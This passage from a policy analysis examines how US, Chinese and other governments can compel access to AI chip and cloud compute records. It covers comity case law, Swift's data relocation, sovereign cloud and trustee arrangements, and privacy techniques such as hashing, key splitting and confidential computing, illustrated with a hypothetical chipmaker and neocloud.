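On 30 November 2026, three parts of the US government published an advisory about these decrees and three others, which cover minerals, border control and chip designs. It warned that "all U.S. companies with business-related interests in China should be concerned", according to *US warns firms of six Chinese decrees* (Stan, 2026). Companies could face penalties for auditing or otherwise checking suppliers, or for obeying American sanctions and export controls. The border control decree also permits exit bans on Chinese citizens who break China's export rules, according to *China Decrees Put American Companies at Greater Risk, U.S. Warns* (China Money Network, 2026).

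China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day that American restrictions were the real source of risk. It said its own measures were defensive and did not target any country, and that companies that followed Chinese law had no reason to be concerned, according to Global Times' *China rejects US business risk warning, citing double standards* (2026). That assurance does little for a company that would have to break American law to follow Chinese law.

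China had used Decree 835 sparingly by August, when CMS knew of no prohibition orders and no names on the Malicious Entity List. A consultant quoted in ABC News' *Foreign executives' concerns grow over China as US warns of risks* (2026) said the decrees codified powers the Chinese government had long held. But China has become more willing to use similar powers. Morgan Lewis counts 67 additions to an older blacklist, the Unreliable Entity List, in 2025, up from three in 2024. It also describes a lawsuit under China's anti-sanctions law that settled for 99.7 million yuan (about $14 million).

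### How American courts weigh foreign law

The CLOUD Act's special motion covers only content, so a company that wants to withhold compute records because of foreign law has to rely on comity. Comity is the weight a court gives to another country's laws and interests when its own order would conflict with them.

The leading case began when a light aircraft crashed in Iowa in 1980, injuring two people. They sued the French state-owned manufacturer, Aérospatiale, and asked for documents it kept in France. French law made it a crime to hand over such documents for foreign proceedings except through treaty channels. Aérospatiale argued that the plaintiffs had to use the Hague Evidence Convention, under which the French authorities would collect the evidence.

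In 1987 the Supreme Court held that the convention was optional and that a blocking statute does not take away an American court's power to order disclosure. It told judges to look at each case and listed five relevant factors:

- how important the documents are to the case
- how specific the request is
- whether the information originated in the United States
- whether there is another way to get it
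- how much refusing would harm important American interests, and how much complying would harm those of the country where the information is

Many courts also consider the hardship for the company and whether it has acted in good faith. They give less weight to a law that its own government never enforces.

US courts sometimes defer to foreign law. In 2011 a federal magistrate judge in New York told the jeweller Tiffany to request three Chinese banks' records on alleged counterfeiters through the Hague Convention first. In 2021 an appeals court threw out a $147 million judgment against Chinese vitamin C makers because Chinese law had required them to fix their export prices. Both cases were private lawsuits, and companies have a much harder time relying on foreign law when the US government wants records for a national security investigation.

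### The three Chinese banks

In December 2017 American investigators subpoenaed three Chinese banks for records, held in China, on a Hong Kong front company. The investigators suspected that the company had laundered more than $100 million for a state-run North Korean business, helping North Korea get around sanctions on its nuclear weapons programme. The court did not name the banks, but the *Washington Post* reported that they appeared to be Bank of Communications, China Merchants Bank and Shanghai Pudong Development Bank.

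Two of the banks had branches in the United States and received grand jury subpoenas. The third had none, so the Justice Department subpoenaed it under the Patriot Act of 2001, which allows subpoenas to any foreign bank that has an account with an American bank for handling dollar payments.

The banks argued that Chinese law forbade them to hand over customers' records directly and that they would face punishment if they did. They said the United States should instead send a request under its legal assistance agreement with China. The Chinese Ministry of Justice supported them and promised to process such a request. The US government answered that China had a poor record of responding to these requests.

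On 18 March 2019 Beryl Howell, the chief judge of the federal district court in Washington, ordered all three banks to comply. She accepted that the records' origin in China counted in the banks' favour, but found that other factors outweighed it. In April she held the banks in contempt and fined each $50,000 a day, but suspended the fines while they appealed. The appeals court upheld her orders on 30 July.

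At $50,000 a day, those fines would reach $700,000 after 14 days, roughly the maximum fine for breaking Article 36 of China's newer law. The third bank also risked losing its American account, and with it an important way to make payments in dollars. A neocloud that depends on American chips could similarly lose access to them.

The same factors suggest how a court might treat Larkfield if prosecutors subpoenaed sales emails on its Shanghai server while investigating smuggled chips:

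| Factor | The three banks | Larkfield's emails in Shanghai |
|---|---|---|
| Importance | Records could trace money for a weapons programme | High if they show where the chips went |
| Specificity | One front company's accounts | Good for one buyer, poor for the whole server |
| Origin | China | China, though head office may have sent some of them |
| Alternatives | The court doubted that a treaty request would work | Copies in California might make the Shanghai ones unnecessary |
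| National interests | Stopping North Korea's nuclear programme outweighed bank secrecy | Export controls would weigh heavily, but so might an official Chinese ban |
| Hardship | Severe punishment seemed unlikely, as the Chinese state partly owned the banks | More serious, because Larkfield is foreign and has staff in Shanghai |

Larkfield would have a better argument about hardship than the banks did, especially if the Ministry of Justice had issued a prohibition order against it. It would probably still lose, because it is an American company and the case would concern national security. In January 2021 Congress barred courts from canceling a Patriot Act subpoena to a bank solely because it conflicts with foreign secrecy law. That provision does not apply to chipmakers or cloud companies.

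### Selat's choice

Selat, the Malaysian neocloud, has until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence for the 2,000 chips it rents to the AI developer whose parent company is in Hangzhou. Selat already knows the parent's name, but suppose Larkfield and BIS also want signed proof of who ultimately owns the group and who uses the chips, and Selat asks the developer for both.

Chinese law probably does not yet forbid the developer from answering. Article 36 covers requests from foreign authorities for data stored in China, but Selat is a private company and the developer may have the documents in Malaysia. The parent would risk more by sending files from Hangzhou knowing that Selat would pass them to BIS, because Chinese officials could treat Selat as a go-between. The group's ownership may also be public in Chinese company registers.

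An announcement from Beijing could change this before the deadline. When the United States released the remote access rule, China's Ministry of Commerce threatened unspecified countermeasures, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). The 2021 blocking rules seem to fit, since the American rule restricts business between Chinese companies and a third country. An order under them would bind the parent in Hangzhou but not Selat, although the parent could sue Selat in China for complying with the American rule. If the Ministry of Justice used Decree 835 instead, its ban would also apply to Selat, at least formally.

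| Company | If it breaks the American rule | If it breaks a Chinese ban |
|---|---|---|
| Selat | Fines of up to twice the value of the transaction, and no more American chips | A place on the Malicious Entity List, a lawsuit in China and the loss of Chinese customers |
| The developer and its parent | Loss of the rented chips | Fines, and under Decree 835 limits on trade, data transfers and travel |
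| Larkfield | Fines, prosecution and loss of its right to export | Seizure of assets in China, lost sales, and travel bans or prosecution for staff |

Selat will probably side with the United States. It has no property in China for a court to seize. If it charges $2 per chip-hour, the developer's contract brings in about $35 million a year, but Selat could rent the same chips to someone else. It cannot easily replace Larkfield as a supplier. This calculation would change if Selat could buy equally good Chinese chips.

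Selat would still have reason to avoid a public quarrel. According to Morgan Lewis, the riskiest thing a company can do under the new decrees is drop a Chinese customer to comply with foreign export controls. Selat might therefore ask only for the ownership documents it needs, suggest that the developer seek an exemption from Beijing, and apply for the licence in the meantime. If that failed, it could let the contract expire or offer a new one small enough to stay below the American threshold (at most 757 chips, if they are as fast as H100s).

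Selat already knows about the parent in Hangzhou, so it would have to assume the worst if the developer refused to answer. A Chinese ban on sharing the ownership documents could keep them from BIS, but the developer still would not get its chips.

Larkfield, which has an office and employees in Shanghai, has more to lose in China than Selat does. Beijing could accuse Larkfield of promoting the American rule if the company requires customers to ask about Chinese owners before it will sell to them.

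## Do foreign storage, separate companies or local operators keep records out of reach?

Moving a record abroad does not put it out of a government's reach if the vendor can still open it and the government can give the vendor orders. Four common arrangements remove progressively more of the vendor's own access: storage abroad under the same company, a separate subsidiary, a local operator that runs the vendor's technology, and an unrelated trustee that controls who can open the data.

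To test each arrangement, it helps to ask who can obtain the data in practice, who can push software updates and who can dismiss the staff. Someone who can push updates could change the software that handles a record so that it sends a copy elsewhere, and few employees refuse an instruction from someone who can replace them.

### How US law treats three designs of cloud

*Legal Access to the Global Cloud* divides clouds into three designs and predicts how American courts would treat each.

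A "data shard" cloud, of which Google's was the leading example, breaks files into pieces and keeps moving them between data centres around the world. In a 2017 Pennsylvania case, a judge found that Google could retrieve its customers' data only through a team in the United States, so the search would happen there. US law therefore treats searches of such clouds as domestic. A treaty request would not work anyway, because nobody would know which country to ask.

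A "data localization" cloud keeps data in one country or region, either because the law requires it or because the company chooses to. In a complete version, only people in that region can open the data. Microsoft's Irish data centre was a partial version, since staff in Washington state could open the emails stored there. The CLOUD Act covers both versions. When a court weighs foreign law, a provider with a complete version has a somewhat better argument against disclosure because its ties to the United States are weaker, but the court can still order disclosure if the evidence is important enough.

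In a "data trust" cloud, one company maintains the hardware and software, while a trustee in another country controls access to the data and holds the encryption keys. If the first company is American, it can argue that it has only encrypted data and so lacks possession, custody or control of the information. It would refer American investigators to the trustee, who would respond under local law. Schwartz also thinks US intelligence agencies probably could not compel a foreign trustee to cooperate, although they could still spy on it.

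This last prediction rests on legal argument, not on a court ruling about a trustee. Microsoft, the only company using the design at the time, helped fund the research. The argument also works better for customers' files than for most compute records. A cloud provider's invoices, for example, are its own business records, and it can hardly give up access to them.

### What Swift gained by moving its data

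Swift, a Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, is the closest precedent for a multinational company whose records several governments want. Its messages show who paid whom, much as a cloud company's records show which customers rented which services. In 2006 Swift served about 7,800 financial institutions and carried more than 11 million messages a day.

Swift (2006) explained that it had always stored messages in two centres, one in Europe and one in the United States, which mirrored each other in real time so that one could take over if the other failed. The US centre therefore held a copy of every payment message between two European banks, which Swift kept for 124 days.

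After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury began serving subpoenas on Swift's American branch. The branch was not a separate company, so the subpoenas bound Swift itself. The Belgian Privacy Commission's *Summary of the opinion on the transfer of personal data* (2006) called the subpoenas "non-individualised and mass requests". Swift sent large sets of messages to what the commission described as a black box, which Treasury staff could search for people linked to terrorism.

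Swift negotiated some limits, including real-time monitoring of the searches. It said a court challenge would almost certainly have failed, and that the Treasury would then have obtained the data without those limits.

Newspapers revealed the programme in June 2006. That September the Belgian commission found that Swift had broken European privacy principles and should have told the authorities from the start. Belgium's prime minister acknowledged that Swift was caught between American and European law but said his government would not go to court to stop the transfers (Los Angeles Times, *Belgian Panel Finds SWIFT Deal With U.S. Violates EU Privacy Law*). Two years later the commission concluded that Swift had complied with Belgian law and had been obliged to obey the subpoenas, according to the main points of the decision published by Swift (2008). European law had not kept a European company's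 records from the United States while the company stored a copy there.

#### The Swiss centre

Swift decided to change where it kept the copies, saying the redesign would add capacity, reduce costs and "allay data privacy concerns" about the subpoenas. Swift's *Distributed messaging topology enables multiple processing zones* announced that the board had approved a new centre in Switzerland. DatacenterDynamics reported that Swift expected the centre to be running by the end of 2009.

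Swift has divided its traffic into two zones since 1 January 2010. According to Swift's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the European zone now uses centres in the Netherlands and Switzerland, and the trans-Atlantic zone uses centres in the United States and Switzerland. Every message still has a backup, but messages within Europe are no longer backed up in the United States.

Jean-Louis Bruguière, a former French anti-terrorism judge who had reviewed the American programme for the European Commission, had warned that the move might "seriously compromise" the programme (Agence Europe, *Moving SWIFT to Switzerland creates a problem*, 2009).

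Swift interrupted US access when it split its traffic. The EU and the United States drew up an agreement to restore access, but the European Parliament refused consent, and in February 2010 EU governments ended the agreement's provisional application (Parltrack's *EU/USA agreement*). A revised agreement took effect on 1 August, seven months after the split.

#### The 2010 agreement

Article 4 of the *Agreement on the processing and transfer of financial messaging data* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2010) created this procedure:

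1. The Treasury serves an order under US law on Swift in the United States, for data stored in the EU.
2. It sends a copy to Europol, the EU's police agency.
3. Europol checks that the order identifies the data clearly, shows why the Treasury needs them and asks for as little as possible. The order may not seek data on the Single Euro Payments Area, the system for ordinary transfers in euros.
4. If Europol approves, the order becomes binding in the EU as well as the United States, and Swift sends the data to the Treasury.

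The Treasury may search the data only if it has reason to believe that the subject is linked to terrorism or its financing. It must delete within five years any messages it has not extracted.

Europol's checks on American requests were weak at first. In 2011, the European Parliament heard that Europol's supervisory body had found the first four requests too abstract for anyone to verify. Statewatch's *EU-USA SWIFT Deal* (2011) noted that Europol had approved all four. The EU's data protection supervisor inspected Europol in 2019, concluded that it generally verified requests well, and made eight recommendations (eucrim's *Compliance with Terrorist Finance Tracking Programme Agreement*).

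The European Commission's *Joint Review Report of the implementation of the Agreement* (2022) shows that the process had become routine. Over three years, Europol received 33 requests and took an average of two days to check each. Treasury analysts ran 29,807 searches. Independent overseers, including one appointed by the Commission, reviewed all of them, queried 697 and blocked 114, or about 0.4 per cent. European authorities also sent the Treasury 508 search requests. The Treasury still does not disclose how many messages it receives.

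So the move did not keep Europe's payment messages from the United States for long. It forced the United States to negotiate, and the EU obtained a say over each request, an overseer inside the programme and leads for its own investigations. Messages in the trans-Atlantic zone gained no protection, because the American centre remains subject to ordinary subpoenas, as Swift's *Terrorist Finance Tracking Program* confirms. The best-protected payments may be the euro transfers that banks send through a Swift service that keeps no archive, because there is no stored file for anyone to demand.

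The Treasury may not have needed to negotiate under American law. Swift still had a branch in the United States, so a court following the reasoning in the Bank of Nova Scotia case might have ordered Swift to retrieve messages from Europe. But seeking such an order would have brought the Treasury into conflict with European governments whose help it wanted against terrorism, and with a company that central banks oversee because the world's payments depend on it.

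Swift's approach may not work as well for a chipmaker. Swift's home state was Belgium, so moving data out of the United States removed the data from a host state. An American chipmaker that did the same would still be fully subject to its home state's power. Malaysia, acting alone, would also have much less bargaining power than the EU did.

### A separate subsidiary: Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud

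Amazon opened its European Sovereign Cloud in Brandenburg, Germany, in January 2026. It set up German companies to run the cloud, with managers who are EU citizens and staff who live in the EU. The cloud has its own billing and usage-metering systems, and Amazon says customers' account settings stay in the EU along with their files. These measures are unusually helpful for protecting compute records, which many promises about "customer data" do not cover.

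The staff in Europe can obtain the data, and Amazon's American headquarters is not supposed to be able to. But Amazon owns the German companies and writes the software. German law lets the owners of a private limited company give its managing directors instructions and normally dismiss them at any time. The directors could refuse an instruction that broke EU law, and might well do so. An American court would still very probably find that the parent controls the records, and it could fine the parent until the subsidiary handed them over. Microsoft, which has a similar ownership structure, told French senators under oath that it could not guarantee that American authorities would not obtain such data.

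A subsidiary of this kind is more effective at keeping out the governments of other countries where the company operates. If engineers in Shanghai or Mumbai have no logins for the German database, the Chinese and Indian governments cannot use them to open it. Either government could still put pressure on the American parent, but head office would notice.

### Local operators: Bleu and S3NS

France has tried to deal with ownership directly. Its cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, awards a qualification called SecNumCloud to cloud services that meet a demanding security standard. Since 2022 the standard has included rules against access under non-European law:

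- The provider must have its headquarters in the EU.
- No single shareholder from outside the EU may hold more than 24 per cent of the capital or votes, and all such shareholders together may hold no more than 39 per cent.
- These shareholders may not have a veto or appoint most of the board.
- A supplier from outside the EU, or under the control of a company outside it, must have no technical means of obtaining the data.

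Two American investors with 20 per cent each would be within the individual limit but would together exceed the collective one. The 24 per cent limit is just below the 25 per cent threshold for control in US banking law.

The standard also requires providers to keep technical data in the EU, including infrastructure logs and administrators' identities. It therefore protects some records about customers as well as their own files.

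Two French companies offer American cloud technology under these rules. Bleu, which belongs to the telecoms company Orange and the consultancy Capgemini, runs Microsoft's software. S3NS, which the defence company Thales controls, runs Google's. Both resemble the licensed operators that Amazon and Microsoft use in China, but the French arrangement is meant to keep the US government out.

| Service | Who owns the operator | Who writes the software | SecNumCloud |
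|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud | Amazon | Amazon | Ineligible because of its ownership |
| Bleu | Orange and Capgemini | Microsoft | Designed to qualify |
| S3NS | Thales, with Google as its partner | Google | Qualified in December 2025 |

Bleu and S3NS employ their own staff, so Microsoft and Google cannot dismiss an administrator who refuses to hand over a file. The two American companies also have no general right to the operators' records, which makes it much harder for a US court to find that they control those records.

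Updates are the weaker point because both operators depend on a steady supply of new code from the United States. They check the code before installing it, which should catch a crude attempt to copy data but could miss a small change hidden in a very large program. Refusing all updates would leave the service exposed to ordinary hackers.

Courts have not settled whether the US government could make a company write such a change. In 2016 the FBI obtained an order requiring Apple to create software to help unlock an iPhone. Apple challenged the order, and the FBI dropped the case after finding another way in. The US government could more easily forbid an American company to supply updates at all, which would give the government leverage over the operator but no data.

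SecNumCloud could also conflict with NVIDIA's new monitoring requirement. A French neocloud that wanted the qualification would have to keep its technical data in the EU and prevent American suppliers from obtaining it, but Fleet Intelligence would send much of that data to NVIDIA. Unless NVIDIA offers a European version whose data it cannot read, the company may have to choose between the qualification and NVIDIA's chips.

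### A trustee: Microsoft's German cloud

Microsoft tried the strongest arrangement in 2016. Its German cloud stored customers' data in Frankfurt and Magdeburg, and T-Systems, a subsidiary of the telecoms company Deutsche Telekom, acted as trustee. Deutsche Telekom said Microsoft would have no access to customer data unless T-Systems or the customer granted it.

Only T-Systems held the encryption keys. Microsoft had to ask T-Systems for access before an engineer could make a repair that involved customer data. T-Systems checked the request, let the engineer into one service for as long as the repair took, watched the work and then closed the connection. German trust law and T-Systems' contracts with Microsoft and the customers reinforced these technical limits.

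Microsoft could not open the data by itself or fire the people who could, but it still wrote the software. Nextcloud, a German software company, considered the data to be under German control but conceded that a foreign government might force Microsoft to add a back door.

This protection made the service more expensive and less convenient for customers. Nextcloud quoted the German newspaper *Handelsblatt*, which called the service "over-priced, under-performing and unpopular with customers" and reported that it had lost Microsoft more than €100 million. Nextcloud sells a competing product, so it had reason to repeat the worst criticism, but Microsoft's own notices also support the criticism. From August 2018, Microsoft accepted no new customers for the service and added no new features. Microsoft's *Welcome to Azure Germany* attributed the change to "the evolution in customers' needs" and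 directed customers to new German data centres with "market competitive pricing" and a full connection to its global network.

The separation that protected customers also cut them off from much of what they wanted from a global cloud. *Microsoft to Control Future Data Centers in Germany* (Cherry, 2018) reported that Deutsche Telekom would not be the trustee for the new data centres. Microsoft assigned it to help customers move in. The old cloud closed on 29 October 2021, so customers who stayed with Microsoft then had German storage under an American company's control.

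No court appears to have tested the trustee's legal protection before the service closed. The service lasted about five years, as long as US export rules generally require companies to keep a record. A vendor that entrusts records to a trustee therefore needs to decide in advance who will receive them if the trustee's business fails.

T-Systems, described as an "independent German company", also had a tie to the United States. Its parent was the majority owner of T-Mobile US, one of the largest American mobile operators. That ownership alone would not entitle an American court to command T-Systems, but it gave the US government a large business to threaten. Thales and Capgemini have American businesses too. A trustee's reputation or its home country's privacy laws would not remove this pressure.

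### Where could Larkfield put its telemetry?

Three states can currently get the telemetry that Larkfield, the hypothetical chipmaker, keeps in Oregon: the United States through Larkfield, China through the engineers in Shanghai, and Malaysia through Selat's copies and logins. None of the four arrangements would change Malaysia's access, so the table leaves Malaysia out.

| Arrangement | Who can obtain the telemetry | States that drop off the list | States that join it |
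|---|---|---|---|
| Larkfield moves the database to Ireland and keeps all its logins | Larkfield, including its Shanghai engineers | None | Ireland |
| An Irish subsidiary holds it, and only staff in Ireland can log in | The subsidiary, and the parent by giving it orders | None for certain, though China loses the engineers | Ireland |
| An Irish-owned operator runs Larkfield's software | The operator, and Larkfield to the extent that its contract or its updates allow | Possibly China and the United States, except for reports that Larkfield receives | Ireland, and any other state that can command the operator |
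| A Swiss trustee holds the data and the keys | The trustee | China, and the United States except through a treaty request | Switzerland, and any other state that can command the trustee |

The first arrangement is worse than leaving the database in Oregon, because it lets another government demand the records without stopping any government that already could. The second keeps Chinese officers from using an engineer's login, but Larkfield could do that without a new company by leaving the database in Oregon and cancelling the Shanghai logins. China could still threaten Larkfield's sales or its Shanghai staff to make the parent company demand the readings from Ireland.

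Whether a local operator keeps records out of reach depends on how much access Larkfield retains. Larkfield collects telemetry to find failing chips. If the contract lets its engineers in California look up any customer's readings, a US court could order Larkfield to look them up. The operator could instead run the fault analysis itself and send Larkfield only a list of parts to replace. Larkfield would then have much less to hand over, but it would also learn less from the data.

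A trustee with the only keys could protect the readings even if both the United States and China threatened Larkfield, because Larkfield would have nothing readable to hand over. Letting the customer hold the keys would also achieve this, with different drawbacks. As with Swift's move, the United States would have to make a request to another government instead of issuing an order. In a criminal case, it could still ask Switzerland for help, and a Swiss authority would decide whether to give it.

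But Larkfield cannot use a trustee to avoid its duty under US export law to keep and produce records of its exports. If it deliberately put those records out of its own reach, BIS could penalise it or refuse its next licence. BIS could also require direct access to the trustee's data as a licence condition. A trustee is therefore more useful for detailed readings that no rule requires Larkfield to keep, such as how heavily each chip was used on a given day.

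If Larkfield does look for a trustee, it should judge the candidates by which states have power over them. It should check where each candidate is incorporated, who owns it, where its servers and administrators are, and which markets it depends on. A Swiss company with no foreign business adds Switzerland to the list of states with that power. A Singaporean company whose administrators work in Shenzhen adds Singapore and brings China back. A German company that earns most of its profits in the United States adds Germany and leaves the US government able to put strong pressure on it, even if its directors sincerely promise to resist.

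## Do collecting less, encryption and split keys keep records out of reach?

A vendor cannot hand over a record it never made or cannot read. Larkfield, the invented chipmaker, could put some records out of its own reach by collecting less data, leaving the data with its customers, or encrypting it with keys Larkfield does not hold. None of these methods requires a foreign subsidiary or a trustee. They protect detailed telemetry and customers' files much better than sales and billing records, which a vendor needs to run its business and often has a legal duty to keep.

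### Collecting less

Suppose Larkfield only needs to know whether Selat's chips are still in Malaysia. Its servers could time each chip's signed replies, compare the timings with the limit for the approved area, store a "yes" or "no" with the date, and delete the timings. A government that obtained the result would learn whether the chip was in Malaysia, but not which building it was in.

Even the raw timings do not reveal a chip's exact location or expose the data it processes, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best. But a government that also had Larkfield's sales ledger would know the delivery address, and there may be only one large data centre within 20 miles of the estimate.

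*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) estimates that developing firmware for these checks would cost under $1 million, and that the servers that time the replies would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The checks work only once the chips are running in a data centre, so they would miss a diversion in transit.

Avellar and Grunewald also describe a check that needs no telemetry. BIS would pick chips at random by serial number, and their owners would have to ship them to a nearby US embassy or similar office within 24 to 48 hours. But this would require a central register of who owns which chip, which would be as tempting to foreign governments as the one CSET proposes.

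A "yes" is useful only if it is hard to fake. Honest replies vary in speed, so a location system has to tolerate some slow ones. Each millisecond of tolerance lets an operator hide about 100 kilometres of extra cable. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reduces the variation by putting a 5G radio inside the chip's package. In simulations, honest replies varied by 2.60 milliseconds, compared with 39.28 on ordinary 5G. The system rejected every reply relayed from a chip 300 kilometres away, while on ordinary 5G this took a distance of 2,000 kilometres.

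These results come from simulations with one chip per radio cell. The design would require new chips, and it would also create a new compute record. It checks each chip's reply against a phone company's records of which base station the chip is using, to stop an operator from setting up a fake one. If those records were in Malaysia, the police could order the phone company to hand them over.

The reply must also come from the right chip. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access to a chip might extract the secret key it uses to sign its replies. They propose identifying chips by small differences in their hardware instead, and their method identified up to 100 per cent of chips correctly in small tests.

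#### Reporting that use passed a threshold

An operator can report computing use in the same way. Selat could report that it has a customer above the remote access rule's threshold without giving the number of chips or the customer's name.

The chip could also count its own operations. Ansari describes a design called FlexHEG, in which a second processor in a tamper-proof case monitors all instructions and data going to and from the AI chip. This processor could be set to report only when the total number of operations passed a limit. But it would be a single point of failure, and it would have access to far more information than it reported.

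Officials could also work out the exact number of chips from yes-or-no answers if they could choose a new threshold each time they asked. Ten answers would be enough to identify the number among 1,024 possibilities. The vendor therefore has to fix the threshold and the reporting dates in advance.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that a chip could work out its own location and restrict its operation in places subject to export controls. The chip might then not need to report anything, so there would be no location record for a government to demand. But it would also have the sort of remote restriction that NVIDIA rejects as a kill switch. CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the Chip Security Act, says on its page *The Chip Security Act* that the bill cannot be read as requiring kill switches or geofencing.

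### Deleting records sooner

If Larkfield kept telemetry for 30 days instead of 365, a government demanding the data would get about a twelfth as much. Larkfield could also keep monthly totals and delete the detailed readings. The totals would still show how much computing a customer had used, but it would be much harder to tell whether the customer was training a model or running one.

The law limits how far companies can reduce the records they keep. US export rules generally require Larkfield to keep sales records, and any telemetry relating to an export or a diversion, for five years, and India has its own retention rules for cloud providers. Avellar and Grunewald note that the general US rules do not cover logs of which chips are currently in a data centre. But BIS requires such logs, and a report every six months, from data centres it has approved in advance as "validated end users".

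Investigators also need old records. In August 2025, US prosecutors charged two people over chip exports that had allegedly begun in October 2022. On 1 October 2026, police arrested the owner of a California server business in a case involving more than $300 million worth of servers. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that investigators reconstructed both schemes months or years later from shipping and payment records. A vendor that deleted everything after 30 days would have had little to give them.

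### Leaving the record with the customer

Larkfield could let Selat keep its own telemetry and still detect later changes to it:

1. The monitoring program writes its readings to files on Selat's servers. NVIDIA's agent already has an offline mode that does this.
2. Each day, Selat runs the file through a hash function, a calculation that turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing one digit in the file produces a completely different string.
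3. Selat sends only the string, called a hash, to Larkfield, which stores it with the date.
4. If an auditor later asks for the file, Selat hands it over. The auditor calculates the hash again and compares it with Larkfield's copy.

A US order to Larkfield would then produce a list of meaningless strings. Malaysian police could still seize the files from Selat.

Selat has to add a long random number to each file before hashing it. Otherwise, someone who knew the format of a short record could guess its contents from its hash. If the record contained only a customer's chip count, for example, a computer could hash every number up to 100,000 in well under a second and find the match.

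Selat can also arrange the hashes in a tree, hashing them in pairs until only one is left. It gives Larkfield this final hash and can later reveal a single hour's readings without revealing the rest of the year's. A year has 8,760 hours, so an auditor would need 14 other hashes to check one hour's readings, or 448 bytes if each hash is 32 bytes. The hashing takes little time. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), committing to all the intermediate results of an AI model's computation in this way took 5.8 milliseconds.

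A hash shows that a file has not changed since Selat hashed it, but the file may have been false from the start. Selat could also leave some machines out. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) goes further and proposes fingerprinting all the data that enter and leave a group of AI chips, but the method is not designed to find chips that the operator never declared. If Selat deletes a file, Larkfield cannot recover it from the hash, so a regulator would have to treat a missing file as a failed audit.

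The contract matters as much as the software. If the contract gives Larkfield a right to demand Selat's files, a US court could decide that Larkfield controls them. Selat could instead promise to show the files to an independent auditor.

Larkfield would lose its view of faults across all its customers, but each customer could still check its own chips. NVIDIA's agent, for example, has a command that scans a machine's chips and summarises any problems on the spot, according to NVIDIA's *Usage*. NVIDIA now requires foreign neoclouds to use Fleet Intelligence, so it is unclear whether it would let one use only the offline mode.

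### Keys that the customer holds

A cloud customer can encrypt its files before uploading them and keep the key. The provider then can't read the files, so a government that orders it to hand them over gets only scrambled data. This works well for backups, training data and model weights in storage, because the provider only has to store and return them.

It does not work for bills, or for telemetry that the vendor uses to find failing parts, because the vendor has to read both.

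The size of an encrypted file can also hint at what it contains. A model with 500 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up about a terabyte. A provider that sees a customer save a file of that size every few hours could guess that the customer is training a large model and estimate its size.

Some services let the customer keep the encryption key on its own system, which the provider contacts whenever it needs to process a file. The file is readable on the provider's machines during processing, and a government could order the provider to copy it then. If the customer learns of the order, it can cut off access to the key, but it cannot take back what the provider has already copied.

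When the customer holds the key, governments can demand it from the customer. Chinese officials, for instance, could demand it from the developer's parent company in Hangzhou. A government might also order the provider to stop offering this kind of encryption, as the United Kingdom's dispute with Apple suggests.

### Splitting a key

A vendor may not want to trust any single keyholder. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to split a key among n holders so that any k of them can rebuild it, while fewer than k learn nothing about it.

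The method for k = 2 works because two points determine a straight line. In the small example below, any two of three holders can rebuild the key. All the arithmetic is "modulo 11", which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11.

1. The key is 7. Larkfield picks a random number, say 5, as the slope of a line: f(x) = 7 + 5x.
2. It calculates one share for each holder and then deletes the key and the slope:
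   - Holder 1 gets f(1) = 12, which leaves 1.
   - Holder 2 gets f(2) = 17, which leaves 6.
   - Holder 3 gets f(3) = 22, which leaves 0.
3. Holders 1 and 2 can later combine their shares. The slope is 6 − 1 = 5, and the key is f(0) = 1 − 5 = −4, which equals 7 modulo 11.

Holder 1 knows only that the line passes through (1, 1). For each of the 11 possible keys, exactly one slope would produce that share, so all 11 keys remain equally likely. Real keys are numbers with dozens of digits. To require three holders, Larkfield would add a random term in x², because it takes three points to determine such a curve.

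Suppose Larkfield encrypts its telemetry and splits the key among companies in Switzerland, Japan and Brazil. If any two shares can rebuild the key, a government needs power over two of the companies, or help from another government. If all three shares are necessary, it needs the same reach over all three companies, but the data are lost if one company goes bankrupt or loses its share.

To see how large the difference might be, assume that each company has a 5 per cent chance of giving its share to a foreign government over the life of the file, and a 2 per cent chance of losing it. These figures are invented, and the calculation treats the companies as independent:

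| Arrangement | Chance that a government gets the key | Chance that the key is lost |
|---|---|---|
| One company holds the whole key | 5% | 2% |
| Any 2 of 3 can rebuild it | 0.73% | 0.12% |
| All 3 are needed | 0.01% | 5.9% |

Requiring two of three keyholders makes both exposure and loss less likely than relying on a single keyholder. Requiring all three makes exposure much less likely, but makes loss about 50 times as likely as with two of three. It also gives Switzerland, Japan and Brazil a veto each, because any of them could forbid its company to release its share of the key, even to a regulator with a good reason to see the data.

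The companies may not be independent in practice, because two of them might depend on the same foreign market. If the contract entitles Larkfield to get the key back on request, a US court could order it to make that request, so the keyholders need a right to refuse.

Key-splitting also doesn't protect data before it is encrypted. If Larkfield's servers receive readable telemetry and encrypt it an hour later, anyone who can give Larkfield orders can get a copy during that hour. Rebuilding the key creates a similar weakness, because the whole key then exists on one machine. The holders can avoid rebuilding it by using a more complex method that lets each of them do part of the decryption.

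*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests dividing control of the chips themselves in a similar way. The chips would start a frontier training run only if several parties approved it with cryptographic signatures.

### Confidential computing

Encryption normally has to come off before a computer can work on the data. With confidential computing, the data are readable only inside a protected part of the processor, which the machine's operator cannot look into. Larkfield could use it to find faults without seeing its customers' telemetry:

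1. Larkfield loads its fault-finding program into the protected area.
2. The processor calculates a hash of the program and signs it with a key built into the hardware.
3. Selat checks the signature, and checks that the hash matches a program it has inspected.
4. Selat sends its telemetry in encrypted form, so that it becomes readable only inside the protected area.
5. The program gives Larkfield a list of failing parts and deletes the readings.

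A regulator could also use the method to check a fact about a customer's work. Heim and colleagues think that, with more research, cloud companies could let customers prove details such as the type of training data they used, without otherwise revealing sensitive data. For checks between rival countries, *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) proposes putting special-purpose hardware in data centres and running the privacy-preserving calculations in a separate data centre that all sides have verified.

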